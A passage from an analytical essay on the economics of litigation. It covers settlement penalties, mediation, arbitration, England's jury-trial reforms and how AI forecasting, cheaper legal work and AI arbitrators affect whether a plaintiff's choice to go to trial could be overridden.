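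Some thresholds are defensible despite these problems. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too, but 30 miles an hour is easier to defend near a school than 5 or 90. A legislature could publish a threshold in advance for whole categories of cases, which would fit Dworkin's idea of fair play better than a figure chosen during the plaintiff's case. The threshold should also depend on what the plaintiff would lose. Replacing a ten-day trial with a one-day hearing might require only a moderate saving, while closing her claim unheard should require stakes closer to a catastrophe, far above the $35,000 in the worked case.

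### What each view lets a machine do

All these views allow a machine to inform the plaintiff honestly about her odds and costs. They differ about stronger measures.

| View | Charge her for the trial | Ration court time | Decide in her place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, case by case | Yes, if it raises the total | Yes, by benefit and cost | Yes, if v is below $50,000 |
| Rule utilitarianism | Yes, if the general rule works best | Yes, by the best general rule | Only if a practice of overriding works best |
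| Mill's principle | Yes, for harm to others | Yes, to limit harm to others | Never for her own good |
| Dworkin's trumps | Yes, if she can still get a fair hearing | Yes, if it weighs injustice consistently | Not for savings spread across many people |
| Nozick's constraints | Yes, beyond what the public owes her | Yes, if she can still enforce her claim | No, except perhaps in a catastrophe |

The entries for charging and rationing apply to a machine that manages a court. A machine acting as the plaintiff's own agent has no authority to charge her on the public's behalf or to give up her place in the queue. If she couldn't afford the charge, Dworkin's view would require the court to waive it or offer her a cheaper hearing.

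## How courts price or remove the choice

Courts already take some of the measures a welfare-maximizing AI system might take. They charge people for refusing settlement offers, order them to try to settle, hold them to earlier promises not to sue, and decide what kind of trial they may have. These measures differ greatly in how much control they leave to the individual.

### Charging for a refusal

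American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, win or lose. Rule 68 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure adds a mild penalty for plaintiffs who refuse a defendant's formal settlement offer and then win no more than the offer. They must pay the costs incurred after the offer, but these seldom include lawyers' fees, which are the main expense.

In the worked case, the plaintiff would owe nothing under Rule 68. If she wins $100,000, her award exceeds the $45,000 offer. If she loses outright, the rule doesn't apply, because the US Supreme Court held in *Delta Air Lines v. August* (1981) that Rule 68 covers only plaintiffs who win something.

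England goes much further, because the loser there normally pays the winner's lawyers as well. Suppose this rule applied to the plaintiff's case and the winner recovered all her fees (English courts usually award only part). The plaintiff would gain $100,000 or lose $40,000, instead of gaining $80,000 or losing $20,000. With a 50% chance of winning, she would still gain $30,000 on average, but her gamble would be bigger.

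If she is too optimistic, the rule makes a trial more likely. When each side pays its own lawyers, no deal is possible if the gap between their estimates of her chance, p₁ − p₂, times the claim, V, exceeds their combined fees, a + b. When the loser pays, the condition becomes

(p₁ − p₂)(V + a + b) > a + b

A gap of 29 percentage points is now enough, down from just over 40, because someone who expects to win also expects the other side to pay the bill.

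Part 36 of England's Civil Procedure Rules targets refusals more directly. If a claimant turns down a formal offer and then fails to beat it, she normally pays both sides' legal costs from the date the offer expired, even though she won. In a variant of the worked case, the defendant admits he owes something and only the amount is in doubt. The court will award either $80,000 or $20,000, with equal probability, and both sides incur all their legal fees after the offer expires.

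| | No formal offer | She refuses a Part 36 offer of $45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Award of $80,000 | She gains $80,000, he pays $120,000 | She gains $80,000, he pays $120,000 |
| Award of $20,000 | She gains $20,000, he pays $60,000 | She loses $20,000, he pays $20,000 |
| Average | She gains $50,000, he pays $90,000 | She gains $30,000, he pays $70,000 |

The formal offer moves $20,000 of the trial's average cost from him to her. Refusing $45,000 would otherwise gain her $5,000, but now it costs her $15,000, as in the original case. She will therefore go to trial only if she values a hearing (v) at more than $15,000.

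But the price has little to do with what her trial costs society. It depends on the defendant's legal bill and on an offer he chooses, but not on the $10,000 the public pays. An offer of $25,000 would expose her to the same penalty as one of $45,000, because an award of $20,000 falls short of both. If she doesn't value being heard, she will now accept anything over $30,000, whereas before she would have held out for $50,000. So the rule helps defendants settle cheaply as well as helping courts avoid trials.

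Part 36 partly makes up for this by letting claimants make offers too. If a claimant offers to take $60,000 and the court awards $80,000, the defendant normally owes her extra interest, a larger share of her costs and an additional 10% of the award, here $8,000. England also protects most people who sue over injuries from having to pay the defendant's costs if they lose, though if they fail to beat a defendant's Part 36 offer, those costs can still use up their damages. Without such protection, a possible $20,000 loss would deter a poor claimant far more than it would an insurance company.

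### Do the penalties produce settlements?

The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. In *Pretrial Bargaining Behavior within the Shadow of the Law*, Coursey and Stanley (1988) found that people bargaining in a laboratory settled more often when the loser paid, or when a rule like Rule 68 applied, than when each side paid its own costs.

Florida tried a loser-pays rule for medical malpractice claims between 1980 and 1985. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that plaintiffs won more often at trial under the rule and received larger awards and settlements. This is likely because people with weak claims dropped them, which may be a good result but is different from persuading people with decent claims to settle.

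New Jersey strengthened its offer rule in 1994 by letting the side that made the offer recover lawyers' fees. Yoon and Baker (2006), in *Offer-of-Judgment Rules and Civil Litigation*, compared car insurance suits there with suits in nearby states. They found that the change cut the insurer's legal fees by about a fifth and made suits slightly shorter, without clearly changing what plaintiffs received. None of these studies measured how many of the people who gave in had wanted a hearing, so we can't tell from them whether the penalties mainly corrected mistakes or priced out people with a high v.

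### Making people try to settle

A court can also order people to negotiate while leaving them free to refuse any deal. English judges long doubted that they had this power, because in 2004 the Court of Appeal had said that forcing unwilling parties into mediation would obstruct their access to a court. (A mediator helps the parties look for a deal but can't impose one.)

The Court of Appeal changed its position in *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil County Borough Council* (2023). James Churchill said that Japanese knotweed had spread from the council's land to his and reduced the value of his house. The council wanted the court to pause his suit because he hadn't used its complaints procedure. The judges held that a court may order parties to try to resolve a dispute outside court, if the order is a proportionate way to pursue a fair, quick and affordable settlement and doesn't impair "the very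 essence" of the right to a judicial hearing. They declined to pause Churchill's case because by then a pause would have achieved little.

A later case shows that people who insist on a trial don't always mean it. The clothing company Superdry sued Manchester City's owners over the words "Super Dry", which advertised a Japanese beer on the football club's kit. The club's side opposed mediation, arguing that the dispute needed a judge's decision. The judge ordered mediation anyway in late 2024, and the parties settled within weeks.

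England has also made mediation compulsory for most disputed money claims of up to £10,000. Since May 2024, the parties have had to attend a free one-hour telephone session before they can have a hearing. Those who don't attend risk a costs penalty or losing the case. When the service was voluntary, it settled about 55% of its cases, but that figure is a poor predictor of the settlement rate when people are required to attend.

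An earlier experiment is better evidence about reluctant parties. *Twisting Arms* (Genn et al., 2007) studied a London court that automatically referred cases to mediation but let parties object. About 55% of mediations succeeded when nobody had objected, compared with about 48% when somebody had objected and then agreed to attend. Those who dropped their objections were probably less determined than those who didn't, so the true gap between willing and reluctant parties may be larger.

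In the worked case, compulsory mediation looks worthwhile. Suppose it costs each side $1,000. At v = $30,000, avoiding the trial raises total welfare by $20,000, so mediation is worth its total cost of $2,000 if it raises the chance of a settlement by more than ten percentage points. If it fails, the plaintiff has lost $1,000 and some time, but she can still have her trial. If it works, the defendant will usually have offered more than $45,000, since the plaintiff can refuse any offer she likes less than a trial.

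### Giving up a trial in advance

People can also give up the choice before a dispute arises. If the plaintiff's partnership agreement had contained an arbitration clause, a private arbitrator would decide her claim, and an American court would normally refuse to hear it. She would still get a hearing and a binding decision. The partners would pay the arbitrator themselves, so the $10,000 public cost would almost disappear.

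An arbitration clause can be a fair exchange, because each partner gives up the right to take the other to trial and is protected from being taken to trial. In the imaginary town where the right to insist on a trial left everyone worse off, people could use these clauses to waive that right themselves, without a planner doing it for them.

This defence depends on people knowing what they signed. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau surveyed credit card holders for its *Arbitration Study* (2015) and found that fewer than 7% of those with arbitration clauses realized they couldn't sue in court. Even a well-informed person has to guess how much she will want to be heard in a future dispute. A business partner who expected to argue about bookkeeping may care much more about being heard after she discovers a fraud.

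Congress has accepted something like this argument for one category of cases. Since 2022, people who allege sexual assault or sexual harassment have been able to take their claims to court even if they had signed an arbitration clause. They may still choose arbitration after the dispute arises, when they know what it is about.

### The English dispute over jury trials

Since 2025, people in England and Wales have been debating whether to stop tens of thousands of defendants from choosing a jury trial. Magistrates, most of them unpaid volunteers, try minor crimes without a jury, while the Crown Court tries the most serious crimes with a judge and jury. Theft and many other crimes are "either-way" offences, which can be tried by magistrates or in the Crown Court. Even if the magistrates are willing to hear an either-way case, the defendant can choose a jury trial in the Crown Court instead.

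Electing a jury trial is often risky as well as expensive, because the Crown Court can impose longer sentences than magistrates can. Suppose a defendant has a 70% chance of conviction before magistrates and a 50% chance before a jury, and would get six months in prison if magistrates convicted him but ten if a jury did. Electing a jury would raise his expected sentence from 4.2 months to 5. He might still reasonably elect one, since an acquittal could save his job and reputation, and he may think ordinary people should judge him.

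Governments have tried before to stop defendants from choosing a jury trial. In 2000 the House of Lords rejected a bill by the home secretary, Jack Straw, for the second time, by 184 votes to 88. About 18,000 defendants a year were then choosing jury trials, according to The Independent.

The present attempt began with a review of the criminal courts by Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge. The first part appeared in July 2025, and the government's Courts and Tribunals Bill followed in February 2026. *Government's Criminal Court Reforms* (2026), from the British legal charity JUSTICE, points out that the Bill goes well beyond Leveson's proposals.

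| | Leveson's proposal | Bill in February 2026 | Government's plan since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's election | End it for offences with a maximum of two years or less | End it for all either-way offences | End it for all either-way offences |
| Crown Court cases likely to bring up to about three years | Judge and two magistrates | Judge alone | Judge and jury |
| Long, technical fraud cases | Judge alone | Judge alone | Judge alone |

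The first two rows list separate changes. Ending the election lets magistrates keep a case that the defendant wants to move to the Crown Court. The other plan would have removed the jury from many cases that did go there.

Court delays created the pressure for both. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court in June 2026, and almost a third had been waiting for a year or more, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). Each of those cases can involve a victim, witnesses and a defendant who may be in jail, so one more long trial plausibly harms others by making them wait longer. It is less clear how much of that harm the reforms would prevent.

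### How much time would be saved?

Leveson estimated that trials without a jury would take at least 20% less time, a figure he considered conservative. Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2026) records the opposition's Kieran Mullan telling him that people the ministry had consulted might strongly disagree. Other witnesses supported Leveson from experience. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, quotes a former Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett, who expected that "the time saving will be enormous," and Ontario's attorney general, who had "no question" about the benefit.

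A second figure of almost 20%, easily confused with the first, is the fall in demand on the Crown Court that Mullan said the government expected (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 5*, 2026). Shorter trials alone wouldn't achieve that. If the affected cases took up half of all trial time and each became 20% shorter, total trial time would fall by only 10%. Judges, unlike juries, also have to explain their verdicts. One proposed amendment would have delayed the change until the government had evidence on how long defendants would wait for those judgments.

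The House of Commons Justice Committee published its report, *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), on 10 June. According to a statement to the Commons reproduced by Westminster Brief, the committee found insufficient evidence for the predicted 20% saving. It did not conclude that there would be no saving. The legal scholar Michael Zander notes in *A troublesome report for the Ministry of Justice* (2026) that the committee asked for substantial amendments but didn't reject the reforms.

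The committee also found that the plan to decide who got a jury by predicting the sentence would have odd results. Previous convictions usually lead to a longer sentence, so a repeat offender would have been more likely to get a jury than someone with a clean record accused of the same crime. Children usually receive shorter sentences, so they would have been less likely to get one than adults. Nobody intended these results, which came from using the predicted sentence alone to measure how much a jury trial matters.

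On 4 October 2026 the government dropped the wider plan for judge-only trials. The justice secretary, Alex Norris, said he had heard "the strength of feeling" about it. Votes may have mattered as much as evidence in that decision, since the Law Gazette reported that the Bill had passed its first major Commons vote by 304 to 203, with no vote recorded for 88 of the government's Labour MPs.

### What the government kept

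The government still plans to give courts the final say over where cases are heard, so defendants could no longer choose a jury trial in the Crown Court. It says this will stop "criminals accused of relatively minor crimes" from gaming the system. But the trial is meant to determine whether the accused is a criminal. An innocent defendant who trusts a jury more than magistrates makes the same choice as a guilty one who hopes to get lucky, and the government's argument doesn't distinguish between them. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, gave a better reason in Westminster Brief's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026), which is that the change would keep less serious cases from taking up Crown Court time unnecessarily.

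Moving cases to magistrates' courts also moves the backlog there. The committee was "not convinced" that magistrates could cope, and it called the target of 21,000 magistrates by 2029, up from about 15,000 in 2025, "unrealistic," according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* (2026). The ministry replied that it was on track and had appointed 655 between April and June 2026, up from 384 in the same months of 2025. At that pace, adding 6,000 would take more than two years even if no magistrate left, and the committee described retention as a persistent problem. JUSTICE reports that the ministry has also funded 125,800 days of magistrates' hearings this year, up 10% from 114,000, but JUSTICE doubts that this will be enough to handle the extra work.

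Defendants would lose more than the right to choose a jury trial. JUSTICE explains in its briefing that the Bill would let ministers raise the longest sentence magistrates can impose from 12 months to 18 or 24. The Bill would also replace the automatic right to a new hearing in the Crown Court after a conviction with an appeal that needs permission and covers only certain issues. Each change makes the others more serious, because a defendant whom magistrates wrongly convict could face a two-year sentence without having been able to choose a jury trial, and could no longer automatically have the whole case heard again.

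The loss would also fall unevenly. In 2022, 26% of black defendants chose Crown Court trial, compared with 15% of white defendants, according to the Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have 'far-reaching' effect on race relations* (2026). The committee warned that removing the choice could increase black people's mistrust of the criminal courts. The figures don't show why the rates differ. Black defendants may expect fairer treatment from juries, face different charges or receive different advice. David Lammy, who introduced the Bill as justice secretary, concluded in a 2017 review that juries reached consistent verdicts whatever the defendant's ethnicity.

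As written, a rule that removes the choice for all defendants passes Dworkin's test that such rules shouldn't burden a distinct group. Whether it passes in practice depends on the reasons behind those two percentages. The government has promised that the law will require an independent review of the effects on ethnic minorities, but that review would study the harm after defendants had lost the choice.

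The Bill passed the Commons on 13 October and on 1 December reached its report stage in the Lords, one of the last steps, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). It was not yet law in early December.

### Overriding by price, by rule and by case

Even the strongest of these measures takes away less than a forced settlement would.

| | Can the person still have the trial she wants? | Will someone rule on her case if she won't settle? |
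|---|---|---|
| Part 36 penalty | Yes, at a price | Yes, a court |
| Compulsory mediation | Yes, afterwards | Yes, a court |
| Arbitration clause | Only if the other side agrees | Yes, an arbitrator |
| No election of a jury | Only if the court allows it | Yes, magistrates or a jury |
| Forced settlement | No | No |

A price leaves the decision with anyone who can pay it. But nobody calculates the price from the harm a trial does to others. Part 36 uses the opponent's legal costs because they are easy to measure. A machine could set a more accurate charge, but it would need the case-by-case estimates of deterrence that Shavell doubts judges can make.

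One advantage of a rule is that people can argue about it before it applies to anyone. The plan for judge-only trials was public for months, during which MPs questioned the 20% estimate and noticed the problem with children. If a machine had used the same formula to assign cases one at a time, without public debate, each decision might have looked reasonable, and it could have taken years for anyone to notice that repeat offenders were getting more juries.

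Rules also determine who makes decisions about individuals. If defendants lost the right to elect a jury trial, a court would still have to choose a venue for each of them. It would consider how serious the charge is and whether magistrates' powers are sufficient. Unlike a welfare maximizer, it wouldn't weigh the value of a jury to the defendant against the burden on everyone else.

American courts have considered something close to a forced settlement. The Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, offered up to $6 billion to people and governments harmed by the company's drugs. In return, the company's bankruptcy plan would have protected the family from opioid lawsuits, including suits by people who had never agreed to the deal. More than 95% of the creditors who voted supported it. On a simple count of welfare, the case for imposing the deal looked strong, since the money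 would have paid for treatment and the alternative was years of litigation.

In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. It held that bankruptcy law didn't authorize a court to cancel those claims against the Sackler family without the claimants' consent. The ruling interprets a statute, so Congress could change the result with a general rule, as it already has for asbestos bankruptcies. The Sacklers later agreed to pay more, up to $7 billion, under a new plan that a judge approved in November 2025, although the dissenting justices had warned that victims might end up with nothing. People who don't accept the new plan keep their right to sue.

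## How AI changes the cost and forecasting of trials

When a plaintiff refuses to settle, courts base the financial penalty on crude measures such as the opponent's legal bill, partly because nobody can cheaply estimate what a trial would achieve. AI could forecast the verdict, make the trial cheaper, or decide the claim. Some of these changes strengthen the case for overriding a plaintiff who wants a trial, and others weaken it.

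### Who would pay for a forecast?

In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, Joshua Gans (2024) models a company that sells perfect forecasts of verdicts. A buyer can prove what the forecast was, so she reveals it if it favors her and otherwise stays silent. The other side knows she bought it and infers from her silence that the forecast was unfavorable to her, so both sides learn from one purchase.

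Suppose the two sides agree about the plaintiff's chance of winning, p. Gans assumes that they split the savings from avoiding a trial equally, so without a forecast they settle for

t = pJ + ½(c_D − c_P)

where J is the award and c_D and c_P are the defendant's and the plaintiff's trial costs. In the worked case this comes to $50,000. After a forecast, a plaintiff who is sure to win settles for $100,000. One who is sure to lose gets nothing, because the defendant knows she won't go to trial. The average is still $50,000, so neither side would pay anything for the forecast.

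A forecast is worth something to one side if the two sides' trial costs differ. If a trial cost the plaintiff $30,000 and the defendant $10,000, she would bargain from a weaker position and settle for $40,000. With a forecast she would get $90,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $45,000. But the defendant would lose the $5,000 she gained, so if the forecast costs $3,000, both do better by settling immediately for $43,500. Being able to buy the forecast has then raised her settlement by $3,500, although nobody bought it. Gans suggests that this is why forecasting companies sell subscriptions to law firms, which can't tell in advance which side of a case they will be on.

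Disagreement about the odds of winning creates demand for forecasts. If the plaintiff puts her chance at 75% and the defendant puts it at 30%, they go to trial, where she expects to net $55,000 and he expects to pay $50,000. With a forecast, she would expect an average settlement of $75,000, and he would expect to pay $30,000. Each would therefore pay up to $20,000 for the forecast. Gans finds that one side buys it and the case settles, as long as the two sides' costs differ enough for the seller to target a single buyer.

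A forecast could also help a plaintiff whose evidence is stronger than the defendant realizes, because the defendant might trust the forecast more than her word. The American Arbitration Association (2026) sells a similar tool, the Resolution Simulator, which launched in March. It gives one party to a documents-only construction dispute a simulated decision based on that party's own submissions. An opponent would have good reason to discount the result, since the user may have left out damaging documents. A forecast based on both sides' evidence would be more convincing.

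In Gans's model, then, information prevents the trials that optimism causes without overriding anyone, but not the trials that people want for their own sake. If the plaintiff is certain to win, she will accept no less than $80,000 plus her hearing value, v, and the defendant will pay up to $120,000. If she is certain to lose, she will accept no less than v minus $20,000, and he will pay up to $20,000. Either way, they can settle unless v exceeds $40,000, the same limit as without a forecast.

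But forecasting weakens the objection that a forced settlement is less accurate than a trial. On the earlier figures, a forced payment of $45,000 was wrong by $50,000 on average, compared with $20,000 for a trial. A machine that could predict verdicts perfectly could order the defendant to pay whatever a court would have awarded, with the same errors but without the cost of a trial. Accuracy would then no longer be a reason to hold the plaintiff's trial. The remaining arguments would concern her right to take part, how much she values being heard, and what outsiders gain.

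*Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (Casey and Niblett, 2020) considers algorithms that assist or replace the judge. Gans points out that its model has no stage at which a party decides whether to disclose a forecast. With an automated judge, that stage might not matter. If both sides could run the judge's software on the same evidence before filing, they would predict the same ruling and would hold a hearing only if someone valued it for its own sake. In practice, they would probably have different evidence, and each could keep rewriting its submissions until the software produced a more favorable ruling.

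### How good are the forecasts?

An older paper from the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, reports that computers correctly predicted 88% of prosecutors' decisions, 82% of asylum verdicts, 70% of US Supreme Court rulings and 67% of bankruptcy rulings. Today's systems are far more capable, but accuracy figures like these can still mislead. In the California trials that Kiser and colleagues studied, malpractice plaintiffs won only 19.5% of the time, so a program that predicted defeat for every plaintiff would have been right in more than 80% of cases without being useful to any of them.

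The plaintiff needs a forecaster whose percentages are accurate for claims like hers, so that about half of those it rates at 50% succeed. A system trained on verdicts draws only on cases that went to trial, and those cases may be a poor guide to a dispute that could still settle.

Deciding a case well is different from predicting what a judge will do. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, even when the researchers tried to make it behave more like a judge. Ignoring sympathy could be a good quality in a judge, but it makes a model worse at predicting judges who are influenced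 by it. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so newer models may behave differently.

Access to forecasts is also uneven. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) describes Colossus, a program that most large American car and property insurers have used to value injury claims. Insurers that use it can reportedly settle car accident claims for about 20% less than before, and critics allege that some insurers adjust it to produce low offers. Other tools, developed with Walmart, predict how a case will end and what fighting it will cost. A company with such a forecast can quietly settle the strong claims against it and take the weak ones to court, which may push precedents in its favour.

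If a defendant has thousands of past settlements to learn from and the plaintiff has none, the plaintiff may be right to suspect that the offer is low. A welfare-maximizing AI system that learned from the same settlements would treat the low amounts as normal, which counts against overriding people who refuse offers.

### A trial at a fifth of the price

Productivity rises faster in factories than in services that depend on people's time, so those services become relatively more expensive. Economists call this the cost disease. The law professor Michael Abramowicz, in *Law's Cost Disease* (2025), suggests it may be an important reason why trials have become so rare, though he admits that nobody can prove it. Expensive trials give people more reason to settle. If AI makes lawyers much more productive, trials should become relatively cheaper and more cases should go to trial, especially if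 judges become more productive too.

Suppose AI cuts every cost in the worked case by 80%. Each side then spends $4,000 on a trial and the public spends $2,000. The last column shows what happens if the defendant also raises his offer to $49,000, which is the same proportion of the way up the new settlement range as $45,000 was in the old one.

| | Original costs | Costs 80% lower, offer $45,000 | Costs 80% lower, offer $49,000 |
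|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's average value to her, before v | $30,000 | $46,000 | $46,000 |
| Trial's average cost to him | $70,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Refusing serves her if v is above | $15,000 | −$1,000 | $3,000 |
| A trial raises the total if v is above | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Her refusal costs other people | $35,000 | $11,000 | $7,000 |

With the offer fixed at $45,000, the conflict zone moves from between $15,000 and $50,000 to between −$1,000 and $10,000. The negative figure means that refusing the offer makes financial sense for her even if she would slightly dislike the trial. The paternalist's argument therefore no longer holds unless she is afraid of the risk, and that risk is smaller because she can lose at most $4,000 instead of $20,000. At v = $30,000, her trial used to lower total welfare by $20,000 but now raises it by $20,000, so a machine that would once have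 stopped her should let her go ahead.

If the two sides can bargain freely, they go to trial when v exceeds $8,000, and the conflict zone shrinks to values of v between $8,000 and $10,000.

Cheaper trials might not help criminal defendants. Abramowicz argues that the American system raises penalties to encourage guilty pleas, so prosecutors who could try cases cheaply might obtain longer sentences than legislators intended. In the earlier plea-bargaining example, guilty defendants accepted six years rather than face an average of eight at trial. If trials were cheap, the prosecutor could withdraw the offer and try them all.

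### Why the bill may not shrink

There are good reasons to doubt the assumed 80% cut. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, distinguish legal work, such as drafting a motion, from what clients want, such as winning. AI can make the work much cheaper without making winning any cheaper, because each side responds to the other's extra work with more of its own.

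The standard contest model, in which each side spends $25,000 on a $100,000 case, gives the same result. Suppose AI lets each dollar buy five times as much legal work. Because this helps both sides equally, they still spend $25,000 each and their chances of winning don't change, but the judge has five times as much to read.

Curl and colleagues note that when documents became digital, they got easier to search, but there were far more of them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by demanding or handing over too many. In a survey of very large companies, average litigation costs per company rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. They acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish how much of the increase digitization caused. Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce*, published in November 2026, warns of a similar problem in family courts, "agentic flooding," in which automated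 legal demands overwhelm a separating spouse and drive up fees.

They identify two other obstacles. American laws against practising law without a licence may prevent companies from offering AI legal help to people who can't afford a lawyer, and human judges can only work so fast. The second matters more for the plaintiff, because her costs could fall while the public's don't.

If each side spends $4,000 but a trial still costs the public $10,000, free bargaining leads to a trial when v exceeds $8,000, while a trial raises the total only when v exceeds $18,000. The range where the two conflict is still $10,000 wide. But many more people probably value a hearing at $8,000 to $18,000 than at the original $40,000 to $50,000, so the conflict would arise more often.

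### More claims, and perhaps narrower rights

Cheap legal help would also bring new people to court. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel cites estimates that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year and that state courts handle about 100 million cases. Both figures are rough, but if people took a quarter of those problems to court, the state caseload would grow by about 30%.

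Many people who use AI to sue would have good claims that they could never have afforded to bring otherwise, and AI could help them recognize that someone had broken the law. Others would use the same tools to harass people. Arbel doesn't try to predict the balance between these uses.

Shavell's main numerical example suggests that cheaper litigation could have mixed effects. At the original prices, victims sue over harms above $5,000, but suits lower society's total costs only for harms above $22,888. Cutting all litigation costs by 80% reduces these thresholds to $1,000 and $13,000. The new suits, over harms between $1,000 and $5,000, make society worse off, but suits over harms between $13,000 and $22,888 now save more than they cost.

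In *AI and the law*, the economist Henry Thompson (2024) expects the growth in lawsuits to vary by type of case. AI also makes it cheaper to write detailed contracts, which prevent some disputes, so the effect on contract cases is uncertain. A better partnership agreement, for example, might have kept the plaintiff out of court. Thompson expects injury suits to increase because strangers in a car crash have no contract to improve.

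Arbel worries most about how judges would respond. He compares some legal rules to thermostats, which courts adjust when too many cases arrive. Judges might demand stronger evidence, raise the standard of proof or dismiss more claims as trivial. People who could finally afford to go to court would then have weaker rights. This would have much the same effect as an override, without anyone openly deciding that a particular person should be denied a hearing.

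He proposes using AI inside the courts as well, so that their capacity grows with demand. In a complementary proposal, Abramowicz would have judges openly weigh the cost of a trial against its value when deciding whether to grant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. More cases would then reach a verdict as costs fell.

Without such changes, cheaper claims could strengthen the argument for intervening. In the earlier example, the plaintiff's trial delayed 60 people at a total cost of $12,000. If cheaper claims lengthened the queue to 300 people, the delay would cost $60,000. The total cost of her trial would then be $78,000, more than before AI made lawyers cheaper. As before, this added cost is a better reason to shorten her hearing than to close her claim.

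AI may already be making settlement harder. In November 2026, Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reported complaints from lawyers that clients who consult AI get unrealistic expectations, bring up inaccurate or irrelevant cases and second-guess their lawyers' advice. Lawyers have an interest here, and some of their advice may deserve to be questioned. Still, the complaint fits the theory, since Gans's forecast ends disagreement only if both sides believe the same forecast, and two people who consult separate chatbots may each become more confident.

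Such overconfidence is more likely to cause a trial when trials are cheap. At the original prices, the two sides' estimates of her chance of winning had to differ by more than 40 percentage points to rule out a deal. With fees 80% lower, a difference of more than eight points is enough. Mistaken trials would therefore become more common, but each would waste only a fifth as much, so the total waste would be the same if there were five times as many.

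### AI arbitrators and consent

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts decisions for a human arbitrator. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence and check that the system has summarized them correctly. The system then analyses the evidence and drafts an award. The human arbitrator reviews this draft, which the parties never see, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision.

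Both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that the system hadn't produced any awards as of March 2026, partly because of this requirement. A defendant who benefits from delay, or whose opponent can't afford a longer process, has little reason to agree once a dispute has begun. Requiring consent protects people who want a human arbitrator, but it also lets one side deny the other a cheaper hearing.

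The association says early tests cut costs by at least 35%. Those tests covered arbitrations that already run on documents alone, so the figure is weak evidence about trials. If every cost in the worked case fell by 35% and the offer stayed fixed, there would still be a conflict zone from $8,000 to $32,500.

The parties can also consent before a dispute arises. *Don't Kill the Baby!* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) argues that the Federal Arbitration Act already allows people to choose an AI arbitrator by contract, because arbitration lets them set their own standard of fairness. This argument is reasonable for two companies that negotiate a clause, but less convincing for credit card customers, few of whom realize what rights their arbitration clauses take away.

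A Canadian case shows what can happen when an arbitrator relies on AI without the parties' consent. A Quebec care provider and its association claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because their notice was late. His analysis cited five sources that didn't exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitration award) and a real decision that didn't support his point. The Quebec Superior Court set the award aside in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as apparently the first time a court had set aside an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

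The court did not dispute the arbitrator's view that the notice deadline was valid. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the court held the parties were entitled to have their chosen arbitrator decide the dispute and write his own reasons. Like Solum's argument about secret courts, this suggests that a defensible result isn't enough. But the court didn't go as far as Solum, since it said that judges may uphold an award if the misuse of AI couldn't reasonably have affected the outcome. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the invented sources were central to this arbitrator's reasoning.

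The invented cases also made the problem easy to spot. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI if there were no such mistakes. As AI improves, parties may have to depend on arbitrators to disclose how they used it. American law is less settled. According to Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*, a man in *LaPaglia v. Valve* challenged an award that he said an arbitrator had drafted with AI, but the court dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction.

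Quebec's courts have since set stricter rules for their own judges. The lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026) that judges may use generative AI to correct or translate their own text, but not to assess evidence, decide a case or draft reasons, so a judge there couldn't use AI the way the American Arbitration Association does. The difference is easier to defend if the use of AI should depend on consent, because both parties to an AI arbitration have agreed to it, while people in court generally can't choose their judge.

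### Would a hearing before a machine count?

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether litigants could express themselves or be understood.

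Those experiments predate ChatGPT, and the participants judged imaginary cases. If doubts about accuracy caused much of the gap, better systems may have narrowed it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. But people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, and professionals don't have their own money or reputation at stake in a hearing.

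Public approval wouldn't show that an AI hearing satisfied the right to be heard. An AI judge could still meet Solum's minimum standard, as long as what the plaintiff presented could change the result. Checking this might be easier with an AI judge than with a human one, because an auditor could rerun the case without the plaintiff's testimony and see whether the decision changed, which nobody can do with a jury.

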